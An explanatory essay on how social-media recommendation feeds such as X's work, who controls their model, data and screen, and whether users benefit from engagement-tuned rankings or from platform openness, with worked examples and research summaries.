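# Benefiting from recommendation algorithms you do not control, and why platform openness may matter more than the ranking model

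## How a recommendation feed works and who controls each part

A recommender is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. Recommenders fill the home screens of social networks and video sites, pick the next song or clip, and arrange the goods in online shops. One service often runs many of them. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists feeds, advertisements, comment sections, notifications and suggested accounts as places where a single platform may use a separate system. On most large services, the owner writes the recommender, sets its goals and changes it at will.

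X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the software behind its "For You" feed, so it is the easiest large feed to describe internally. Other big services keep their code secret and describe it only in general terms, but the main steps are much the same.

### One refresh of a feed

When a user refreshes X on her phone, the phone sends a request to X's servers, which look up whom she follows and what she has recently liked, replied to and shared. The servers then build a candidate pool, the set of posts the recommender will choose from. This step cuts millions of posts down to a few thousand, because scoring every post on the network for every user would take far too much computing.

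X (2026) describes two main sources for the pool in its code documentation. One, called Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts she follows. The other, Phoenix retrieval, looks for posts from accounts she doesn't follow. One neural network converts her history into a list of numbers, and another converts each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training has tuned both networks so that the total is high for posts she is likely to react to, and the posts with the highest totals join the pool. Filters then remove duplicates, her own posts, posts she has already seen, and posts that come from accounts or contain words she has muted.

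The ranking model then scores the items in the pool. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. For each post, it uses her history to estimate dozens of probabilities, including the chance that she will like the post, reply, copy the link, follow the author, press "not interested" or report it. A formula combines these into one score. The model handles each post independently of the others, so X can store the score even if the pool changes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code, explains that if she refreshes again within three minutes, X may reuse stored scores, which makes the feed look oddly familiar.

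Sorting by score alone could show her eight posts in a row from one busy account, so X lowers the scores of an author's additional posts. An author's top-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and this share never drops below 25%. Posts from accounts she doesn't follow lose 25% of their score. Another step separates similar posts, and a small boost can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place.

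The software picks 50 posts, checks them again for spam, violence and other restricted material, and sends about 35 to the phone. It adds advertisements last. X may move ordinary posts at this point so that each advertisement appears next to material the advertiser finds acceptable.

Finally, X logs what she does. Her reactions join the history that the servers look up at the next refresh, and also become training examples for the next version of the model. YouTube's help pages list similar data: what viewers watch, ignore or dismiss, how long they stay, how they answer surveys, and what people with similar tastes enjoyed. A model trained on reactions to what the feed showed gets no direct evidence about posts that nobody saw, which is one reason to show a few little-seen posts on purpose.

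### The scoring formula

The usual scoring rule is a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

Score = w₁ × P(reaction 1) + w₂ × P(reaction 2) + …

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will react in this way to this post. Each w is a weight, a number that people at the company choose. (Engineers also call the numbers inside a trained neural network its weights; "parameters" is the less confusing name for those.)

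The table compares two posts from accounts the user follows. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and post B is a video of a shouting match at a council meeting. She is less likely to like B than A, but more likely to send it to somebody and more likely to dismiss it. The probabilities are hypothetical, but the weights are X's own. The August 2026 weights come from Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and the newer ones, from a release after 24 November, come from Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

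| Reaction | Probability, post A | Probability, post B | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, after 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copy the link | 0.002 | 0.006 | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | 0.001 | 0.002 | −43.2 | −55.72 |

With the August weights the shouting match wins:

- A: 0.050 + 0.040 − 0.043 = 0.047
- B: 0.030 + 0.120 − 0.086 = 0.064

With the newer weights the photograph wins:

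- A: 0.071 + 0.040 − 0.056 = 0.055
- B: 0.042 + 0.120 − 0.111 = 0.051

The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. X changed two numbers, and the order flipped. (The real formula has many more terms, so a change of this size will often leave the order alone.)

These weights multiply the probabilities that one particular viewer will react in various ways. The formula doesn't count the reports or likes a post has already received. A day after the release, X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct the claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing the August weight for a report (−234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and ignoring the minus sign. According to Antipov, X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like, so the prediction would have no effect without a huge weight. A weight therefore partly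 reflects how rare a reaction is and partly how much the company cares about it, and an outsider can't cleanly separate the two.

Still, the owner chooses the formula and keeps changing it without needing users' agreement. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, a reply counted for 27 times as much as a retweet, according to an analysis cited by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In August 2026 it counted for five times as much. Mick records five successive values for "not interested" between August and the newest release. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk, X's owner, announced two more changes to the ranking in October.

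### Four things that can be open or closed

Four parts of a feed can be open or closed, and a company can open any one of them while keeping the rest closed.

The most discussed part is the model, which consists of the ranking code, the weights in the formula and the trained parameters of the neural network. If these are open, outsiders can study how the system scores a post.

The user controls the settings the owner provides, such as follows, muted words and the "not interested" button. These can have a real effect, since X removes posts with muted words before it scores anything. But the owner decides which settings exist and how much each one counts.

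A feed is built from posts and reaction data. An outsider needs a way to read them, usually an API, which is an interface that lets outside software read from or write to a service. On a closed platform, the owner alone decides who may read the data and rank the content.

The last part is the screen where the feed appears, which for most people is the first screen of an app. Whoever controls that screen decides which ranking loads by default and whether users can replace it.

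### What X published, and what it left out

X's record is a good test of how much opening the ranking model achieves. Twitter, now X, released ranking code on 31 March 2023 without the trained parameters or the data. A critic told Fortune (2023) that the release was "not designed to enable the developer to build a better experience on Twitter". Social Media Today reported that X did not keep the code current, although Musk had promised regular updates.

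A second attempt began in January 2026, when Musk promised to release all the ranking code within a week and update it every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). X did publish a new system that month, but researchers told Engadget that it still lacked what they would need to understand the feed (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The May update included a small working model, but it named the formula's weights without giving their values, and Roberg could not build the code (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, 2026). In July Musk promised to release X's entire codebase and have outside reviewers confirm that it matches the running system, according to TechNews (*馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026).

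The release of 13 August 2026 fell short of that, but it was by far the most substantial so far. It contained the actual weights, the training code and the rules that hide posts. X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, users can download a file showing how the system has treated their account and posts. The release let outsiders find things X had not announced. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) examined the filter for coordinated reply spam, which can set a reply's score to zero. The filter skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and it exempts accounts with a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and officials. Those are policy decisions that people outside X probably could not have learned of without the code.

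The published code still has large gaps. X withheld the instructions it gives to the language model inside that spam filter, to make the system harder to game. *What's missing (2026)*, part of an anonymous guide to the code, lists other omissions: the live model's parameters, the advertising auction, the store of who follows whom, and the way X builds each user's history. Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that without the live parameters, nobody outside the company can check that the published code matches what users get. X has kept publishing since, and Mick counts 211 changed files in the newest release. But Mick could not tell whether a new penalty in that release for posts that fish for replies was in force, because the final switch for it is not in the public code.

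If X filled all these gaps, a developer could copy and run the whole pipeline, but it would have no posts to rank, because Thunder needs a live stream of X's posts. The ranking model also needs each user's history of reactions. Even if the developer obtained both and built a better ranking, X's app would still use X's own. Publishing the code opens the model, but X still controls the data and what its app shows.

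The code alone can't fully explain the feed, as Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) pointed out in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* before Twitter had released anything. What a user sees depends on human as well as machine behavior, so she may see little of a heavily weighted kind of post if other people produce little of it. Outsiders who want to supply a different ranking need the data even more. Middleware, third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content on the user's behalf, can work while the platform keeps its own model entirely secret, provided it can access the posts and change what appears on the user's screen.

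### Why users stay, and why the feed chases engagement

The network effect makes it hard for a developer with a better ranking to start a rival service, because a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Say a user follows 200 accounts on X, and only 20 of them also post on the rival. The rival's feed can draw on only a tenth of the accounts she chose to follow, and even the best ranking model cannot show her posts that are not in its candidate pool. The other 180 face the same problem, so everyone may prefer the rival and still stay on X. A large service also attracts writers and video makers because it has the audience, and it collects more reactions to train its model on, which adds to its advantage.

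Network effects are limited because installing a second app is easy and many people use several services. These effects are also weaker where users mostly watch strangers. Someone who wants good cooking videos doesn't need any particular cook to switch services, though the new service still needs a large supply of videos.

The owner of a network that people are slow to leave has some freedom to choose what the feed is for, and advertising pushes the owner toward increasing the time people spend on it. Advertising income is roughly the number of users, times the minutes each spends, times the advertisements shown per minute, times the price of each. The recommender acts most directly on the minutes. Engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time, is also easier to optimize for because it shows up within hours, while it may take months to learn whether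 people are glad they spent the time. Moehring and colleagues describe how product teams earn rewards for short-term gains in usage and how investors reward firms that deliver large audiences to advertisers.

People can engage with posts they don't like. Moehring and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues argue that it results from design, since creators shape their posts to suit whatever the ranking favors. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study of X's feed, which likewise found that the ranking treats outrage as a sign of interest.

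But an advertising business has a reason not to pursue every click, since users who feel cheated may eventually leave. X's formula includes large negative weights to keep unwelcome posts away from users. YouTube lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its two goals and feeds survey answers into its system. How closely an owner's goals match those of its users probably differs between services and has to be judged from evidence.

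That leaves two claims to test. The first is that users can benefit from a recommender they do not control, even when its owner has tuned it for the owner's purposes. This claim fails if the reactions the system maximizes have little to do with what users value. The second is that openness, meaning outside access to a network's posts, data and screen, helps users more than improving any one ranking model. This claim would be doubtful if outsiders with full access built feeds that were no better than the owner's, or that hardly anyone chose to use.

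## When a recommender built for someone else's goals still helps its users

A user can benefit from a recommender whose owner has no interest in her welfare, as long as the owner's goal is roughly aligned with hers. People tend to click on useful posts somewhat more often than on useless ones, even though they later regret many of their clicks. Software that searches thousands of posts can use that small difference to make much better recommendations.

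### A weak correlation and a large pool

A simplified model shows how large the gain can be. Each post in the candidate pool has a platform score and a benefit to the user by her own considered judgment, both measured in standard deviations from the pool's average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, a post that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected benefit r × s standard deviations above average.

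The platform shows the top-scoring post. With N posts in the pool, that post's score is on average the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.87 for 20 posts, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. So:

Expected benefit of the top post = r × expected maximum of N draws

The table uses hypothetical correlations of 0.5 for a ranker the user picked or built to suit herself, 0.3 for a platform that ranks by engagement, and −0.2 for a platform that tends to promote what she would rather avoid.

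| Correlation r | 20 posts | 1,000 posts | 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| −0.2 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.77 |

When the platform's mediocre ranker can search 1,000 posts, its pick benefits a user 0.97 standard deviations more than the average post, which is better than about 83% of the pool. Her own ranker is much better at predicting what benefits her, but its pick scores only 0.93 if it can search just 20 posts. If it could search the platform's 1,000 posts, its pick would score 1.62.

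The benefit is r multiplied by a factor that grows with pool size, so neither the model nor the pool always matters more. Going from 20 posts to 1,000 raises the benefit by 74% at any positive r, and going from r = 0.3 to r = 0.5 raises it by 67% at any pool size. Larger pools have diminishing returns, and going from 1,000 posts to 10,000 adds only 19%. An outsider with 20 posts needs r = 0.52 to match the platform's benefit of 0.97, while an outsider with 100 posts needs only 0.39. In this calculation, some access greatly helps a developer who has almost none, and complete access adds much less.

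The size of the pool matters more when a feed shows several posts. If the user reads ten posts, the ten that the platform ranks highest out of 1,000 have an average benefit of 0.79. Her own ranker has only 20 posts to choose from, so it has to show half of them, and the average drops to 0.38.

The calculation assumes that both pools are equally good on average, but the 20 posts from people she chose to follow may well be better on average than the 1,000 posts from strangers, even before ranking. It also sets zero at the value of an average post, so a positive result doesn't mean she is better off than if she had closed the app.

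When r is negative, a bigger pool does harm, because a longer search finds a more extreme example of the wrong thing. The sign of r matters more than anything else in the table, but it is hard to determine. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, wrote that the big platforms optimize for metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about". That may be a fair criticism, but even a weak positive correlation is enough for users to benefit in this calculation. Companies mostly measure the score rather than the value to users. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much viewing the recommender adds but avoids precise claims about whether viewers are better off. Shopping offers somewhat better evidence. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by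 Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings left customers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven.

### When the top of the ranking is different

The assumption of normality matters a lot here. Under it, the correlation weakens among the top-scored posts. If r is 0.3 over the whole pool, it is only about 0.1 within the top 1%. The expected benefit still rises with the score, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this case "benign". (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with other distributions, the correlation among the top-scored options can turn negative, and the expected value of the true goal can fall without limit as selection gets stricter.

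A small amount of bait can make the top-ranked post harmful while barely lowering the overall correlation between score and benefit. Suppose one post in 200 is bait, which scores 4 standard deviations above average and leaves the reader 2 standard deviations worse off than an average post would. The other posts behave as before, with r = 0.3, and the correlation over all posts is still about 0.25. A pool of 20 contains bait only about a tenth of the time, so its top post has an expected benefit of about 0.3. A pool of 1,000 almost certainly contains bait, and the expected benefit of its top post is about −1.9.

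Real pools of posts probably contain bait, because creators adapt to the ranking. X's negative weights for reports and "not interested" help only if users press those buttons on the posts that harm them.

### Advice the user can ignore

So far the user has consumed whatever came first, but she can also treat it as advice and scroll past it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person never loses, on average, by looking at free information before she chooses.

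Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains the theorem with a bet on a horse. A $1 bet wins or loses $1, and the horse has an even chance, so betting and not betting are both worth zero on average. A tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 70% of the races after a favorable forecast and 30% after an unfavorable one. Someone who bets only after a favorable forecast makes 20 cents on average. If the tipster is instead wrong 70% of the time, she makes the same 20 cents by betting only after an unfavorable forecast. If the tips are worthless, she ignores them and makes nothing on average. She never does worse than zero on average, because she can always do what she would have done without the tips.

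A platform has a stake in what its feed recommends, but a user who knows how the ranking is biased can adjust for it. Even a negative correlation r between the ranking and what she values wouldn't hurt her, because she would skip the top posts or leave.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* defines one signal as at least as informative as another if every rational decision maker can do at least as well with it. A ranking that software computes from a set of posts and reaction data can't be more informative than the posts and data themselves. This supports open access, because anyone with the raw material could reproduce the owner's feed and could also do something better. But the argument assumes that reading takes no time. At five seconds each, 1,000 posts take 83 minutes to read, and people use recommenders because they don't have that much time.

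Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that the user won't lose. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and must report the results honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It flags 60% of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. Without any test, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With it, the judge convicts everyone flagged and is still right 70% of the time, so all the benefit of the information goes to the prosecutor.

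The same numbers work for a video app. Suppose 30% of videos are worth a user's time (+1 each), the rest waste it (−1), and closing the app is worth 0. A platform that wants her to watch as much as possible recommends all the good videos and three-sevenths of the bad ones. She watches 60% of all videos, half of them are good, and her total gain is zero. Her choices are reasonable given what she knows, but the platform knows more about each video and tells her only as much as suits it.

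In practice, the user probably gets some benefit. If opening the app takes her any time or effort, a platform that wants her to return has to give her something worth coming back for.

The guarantee also depends on how she reasons. If she believes that every recommended video is good, the platform can recommend everything, and she loses 0.4 per video on average. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) notes that several common departures from ideal reasoning have this kind of effect. People who are slow to revise their beliefs, or who read new evidence as support for what they already think, may be better off with less information.

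Good's theorem, as Ahmed and Salow stress, assumes that looking takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunity, which is rarely true. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the usual defense of the principle, that apparent exceptions all involve a hidden downside to learning. In a feed the downside is obvious, because a user has to spend time looking at a post before she can tell that it is worthless.

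### When people watch more than they want to

The option to ignore a feed does little for someone who can't stop scrolling. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party where a guest empties a bowl of potato chips and the host refills it. The host may be right that the guest loves chips, or the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could have safely guessed that they wanted more.

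In their mathematical version, an impulsive side of the user ("system 1") and a reflective side ("system 2") share control. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side while its interest lasts, and each item costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, the reflective side wants to go on with probability q. Once it has had enough, it tries to leave. But each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, in which case she moves on to the next one automatically. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. The averages are:

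Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the period when she wants to be there, and the second covers the overrun. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app at all. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, only the moreishness changes in this table:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net benefit |
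|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Above 0.714 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions get 50% longer while the user's benefit falls to zero. Then she quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no benefit. The same is true when more moreish content is also somewhat better, although her benefit may rise at first before falling to zero.

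A session of 7.5 items can also be very good for the user. If p is zero and her interest lasts longer (q = 0.867), she watches 7.5 items and gains 3.75. You can't distinguish this session from the one that was worth nothing to her by length alone. The r in the earlier calculation is positive when the posts in a pool differ mainly in quality and negative when they differ mainly in moreishness.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy can still give them a bad feed, because it sees only what they do. So a shared goal isn't sufficient for a good feed, just as it isn't necessary. They add that an independent browser plug-in that re-ranks posts using the same behavior would have the same problem. This is a serious reason not to expect much from openness alone. An outside ranker that uses posts, clicks and viewing times to predict clicks and viewing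 times will reproduce the owner's mistakes. To do better, it has to learn something that the behavior doesn't reveal, most simply by asking people.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, shows how little viewing behavior reveals about why someone watched a video. Somebody scrolls past one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. The log would be the same if, for example, he enjoyed the second video and wanted more like it, if it merely caught his eye, or if he thought it a waste of time and would have preferred the one he skipped. It would also be the same if he hate-watched it or if his spouse started talking to him.

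There is decent evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them through the final weeks, and screen time fell by 16%. People who were content with their habits would have had no reason to do this.

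A determined user may be able to train the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game in which the user decides what to open and an engagement-maximizing algorithm responds. Suppose tempting clips hold her for ten minutes and worthwhile ones for four, and she always opens the worthwhile ones. She has to open the tempting ones less than 40% of the time before the algorithm does better by showing her the others. She gives up a little immediate enjoyment with every refusal, so the effort benefits her only if she looks far enough ahead. Users who don't end up serving the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that users need to look much less far ahead if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "I don't want this". On a closed platform, though, only the owner can add that button.

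The owner could also redesign the ranking. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) observes that recommenders have mostly left self-control to users, and proposes an algorithm that separates what enriches people from what tempts them. The algorithm shifts consumption toward enriching items, and the paper argues that creators would then make more of them. An owner whose revenue depends on how long people use the platform has limited incentive to adopt it.

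### Changing tastes

All of these arguments treat the user's tastes as fixed, but what she sees today may change what she wants tomorrow. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a loop in which recommended posts change the user's internal state, which changes her reactions, which in turn train the recommender. The correlation r can then rise either because the system has learned what she values or because she has come to value what it shows, and her later satisfaction would look the same in both cases.

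When a recommender changes what a user wants, it isn't obvious whether her judgment before or after the change should count. Vendrov and Nixon propose using the choices people would make with more information and more time to think, which is sensible but hard to measure. Some changes are welcome. Brown discusses a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after noticing that Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting stories and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. Brown worries that people may misread such hints because they can't see why the system chose an item. It may have responded to their neighborhood rather than to anything they did.

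### Staying because everyone else does

A user with perfect self-control, stable tastes and a good feed might still wish the app didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and made the offers real so that students had a reason to answer truthfully.

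TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to quit alone, and Instagram users wanted $47. When the researchers told them that other participants at their university would get offers to quit too, the figures fell to $39 and $37, which is the ordinary network effect. The researchers then asked about switching off the app for every participant on campus, including the student. TikTok users would pay an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users would pay $6. People who didn't use the apps would pay even more.

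People stay on apps they wish did not exist because other people's use makes it worse to be a non-user. Among users who wished their app did not exist, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of participants wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included as a comparison because it has no social side. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out, in an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, that such a trap needs no weakness of will or mistaken beliefs, since each student is right to stay given that the others do.

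This is a gap in the value-of-information argument, which compares using the feed with ignoring it while everything else stays the same. For a trapped user, both options may be worse than a world without the app. So the fact that users keep coming back, which companies like to cite, doesn't prove that the app benefits them.

The evidence has limits. The participants were college students, who use these apps heavily and live close to their friends. The Instagram result is also much weaker than the TikTok one, with 46% of Instagram users putting a negative value on the app's existence, compared with 60% for TikTok. The students were valuing the whole app, so their answers are weak evidence about the ranking. A better ranking model might even worsen the trap by making the app harder to do without. Outside access could plausibly ease it, because a student who can follow her friends' posts from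 another service misses less when she leaves, though Bursztyn and colleagues did not test this.

### Why outside options matter

In the essay *Economic AI Safety*, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt starts from the fear that recommenders manipulate people. He considers two popular remedies, privacy and user control, but thinks neither will solve the problem.

A user who forbids the company to use her data gets a much less useful feed, as anyone can check by opening YouTube in a private browser window. In the earlier calculation, a ranker that knows nothing about her has an r close to zero, so choosing from a large pool of posts gains her almost nothing. This slightly overstates the loss, since some posts are better than others for nearly everyone. Few people will accept a much worse product for the sake of privacy, and Steinhardt adds that privacy doesn't guarantee protection from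 manipulation.

Settings have a different weakness in that users rarely change them. Vendrov and Nixon observe that managing detailed preferences on Facebook took so much effort that "almost nobody uses them". Even an enthusiast can specify only some of what she likes. If the system knows only that she liked *Firefly* and *Star Trek*, it needs information from other viewers or from reviews to guess that she might like *Star Wars*. The system has already determined most of her options before she makes a choice. Outside developers also need information about other people's reactions, so access to posts without reaction data may not help them much.

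According to Steinhardt, the chance to go elsewhere protects customers in ordinary markets. Shops and brands also decide most of what people see and try to influence them, but a clearly bad product eventually loses customers as word spreads. There is only one Facebook, so a user whose feed stays bad has no obvious recourse, and the company earns its money from advertisers. Steinhardt suggests letting many products generate alternative versions of the Facebook feed. Because of network effects, this would probably require rules that force services to be compatible or to share data.

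In the video app example, an outside option helps the user even though the platform still pursues only its own goals. When closing the app was worth 0, the platform could fill half of its recommendations with bad videos. If a rival feed is worth 0.5 for each video she would otherwise have watched, she will follow a recommendation only if at least three-quarters of the recommended videos are good. The platform can then recommend only one in seven of the bad videos, and her payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. She gains even if she never leaves, provided the threat is credible. Whether enough people would switch is an empirical question.

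Steinhardt doesn't think competition would be enough, because customers punish only the faults they can see. People took a long time to recognize lead poisoning, and a feed could do similarly slow damage to what its users know and want. But such harm may be small or absent. Vendrov and Nixon's essay originally listed harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization, but they later conceded in a note that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative". We would expect weak evidence whether the harms were minor or serious but slow.

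Steinhardt tentatively suggests a market for auditors who would examine recommenders and report bad effects, with rival auditors to keep them honest. But Steinhardt is unsure that most people could understand the reports or tell which auditors to trust, and doesn't claim to have a solution. If one network had several rankers, researchers could at least compare groups of people who had spent years using different feeds drawn from the same posts. While everyone uses the owner's ranking, only the owner can run that comparison.

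## What users can do on a closed platform

A user who dislikes her feed but wants to stay on the service can click more carefully, so that the system learns something different about her. She can also use the tuning tools the owner provides, or install software that rearranges the feed after it reaches her device.

### Training the feed by clicking carefully

*Training the YouTube Algorithm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes its author's two-year attempt to get YouTube to recommend only music and dance lessons. The author enjoyed those and felt worse after watching anything else on the site. The author opened a new Google account, clicked only on music and dance lessons, and pressed "Don't recommend channel" whenever something else appeared. That button worked better than "Not interested". To watch other videos, the author used a private browser window or a different account.

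After two years, 84 of the first 85 recommendations on the home page were music. The exception was a *Doctor Who* clip, which the author attributed to having played a piece from the show's soundtrack. The post mentions no dance lessons among the 85, so the feed may have narrowed to the stronger of the two interests.

People who replied had mixed results. One spent about three hours on the initial training and a couple of days clearing out stragglers, and then saw only music. Another could never remove the last 10–20% of unwanted items, and suspected that YouTube was trying out random videos, showing generally popular ones, or filling fixed slots with news and hit songs. This commenter eventually used a browser add-on to hide the home page and the suggestions beside each video, but still called YouTube's recommendations "super awesome" for classical music and credited them with introducing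 the composers Schnittke and Bruckner.

These are anecdotes from a few determined people, and music is an easy case because software can readily distinguish it from other content. Training a feed to show political news without the shouting would probably be much harder.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote a guide to training TikTok for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in late 2022 or early 2023. To add an interest, he suggests searching for it and following one or two accounts, because TikTok may never detect a niche interest on its own. Once the user watches such videos, TikTok shows more of them. To reinforce a topic, users can watch a video to the end or let it loop. Liking a video doesn't help, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Narayanan cites.

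Narayanan advises users to watch trashy videos as many times as they like and then tap "not interested". This is easier than scrolling past something tempting, and Narayanan found that TikTok responded to it more. A button that counts for more than viewing time lets users avoid most of the self-denial in Shirali's model. But users have to remember that the button exists, and TikTok had put it under the "share" menu.

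### Do the buttons work?

The effect of any action depends heavily on the service. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, ran controlled experiments on the home pages of YouTube, Reddit and X. On YouTube, likes and viewing had the strongest influence on which topics appeared. On Reddit, the topics depended almost entirely on which communities an account had joined. On X, most actions had little effect, and the most noticeable effect, from following accounts, was moderate. They also found strong evidence that X played down politics, because its feed responded quite differently when a user interacted with political posts.

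A like strongly affected recommendations on YouTube but, by the Journal's account, had no effect on TikTok. A user who works out one service's rules can't assume that they apply on another, or that they will still apply next year. X, for example, has published a different ranking system since Habib and colleagues tested the platform.

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Pressing it sent YouTube a different signal depending on the volunteer's group, and no signal in the control group. Mozilla then compared how often each group kept getting similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, deleting the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike"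 prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it, each using a single method repeatedly. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a video.

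The two studies' results are compatible because they tested different kinds of use. Mozilla's volunteers had long, mixed viewing histories, so a single press competed with years of viewing. The automated accounts had a short history and one unwanted topic, and they could keep pressing the button indefinitely. The button probably works for someone who keeps pressing it, but does little for someone who presses it now and then. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know the button existed, so many people never press it.

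### Strategic clicking, alone and together

Some people adapt their behavior to what they think the system tracks. Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They told some participants that the player learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much. Nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behavior this way on real services, and some ignored posts they enjoyed to avoid getting too many like them.

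Users who try to steer their recommendations can end up avoiding things they would enjoy. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), by Andreas Haupt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Chara Podimata, models a system that observes a new user's choices for a while and then settles on what to recommend. A user who loves medieval music may also enjoy the occasional chart hit. If she plays one, the system may classify her as a typical listener and stop recommending medieval music, so she avoids hits she would have liked. Misclassification harms people with unusual tastes the most.

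Users who choose their clicks to influence later recommendations can also cause problems for the platform's owner. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a theoretical paper by Cen, Ilyas and Madry, shows that this behavior can improve a platform's results in the short run but distort its data. The clicks reflect the current algorithm as well as people's tastes, so they are a poor guide to what users would do under a different algorithm. An owner therefore has some reason to build a system that people can use without acting strategically.

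Users can also try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people who use services with recommendation algorithms, and 32 said they had interacted with posts, or avoided them, to influence someone else's feed. On TikTok, readers have organized to boost books by marginalized authors.

Suppose eight readers each rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and two readers do the reverse. Systems that learn from similar users look for shared patterns of taste and, with limited data, keep only the strongest. The strength of a pattern, as usually measured, is here the square root of the number of readers who share it, which is 2.83 for the popular book and 1.41 for the niche one. If the system can learn only patterns stronger than 1.5, it misses the second taste and recommends the popular book to everyone.

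Now suppose two of the eight help by rating the niche book 0.8. The weaker pattern rises to 1.67, the system learns it, and the two niche readers get the book they want. The helpers still get the popular book because they rate it higher. If they had rated the niche book 0.4, the pattern would have reached only 1.49 and nothing would have changed. If they had rated it above 1, the system would have recommended it to them too. Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of this and give an algorithm for finding a rating that works.

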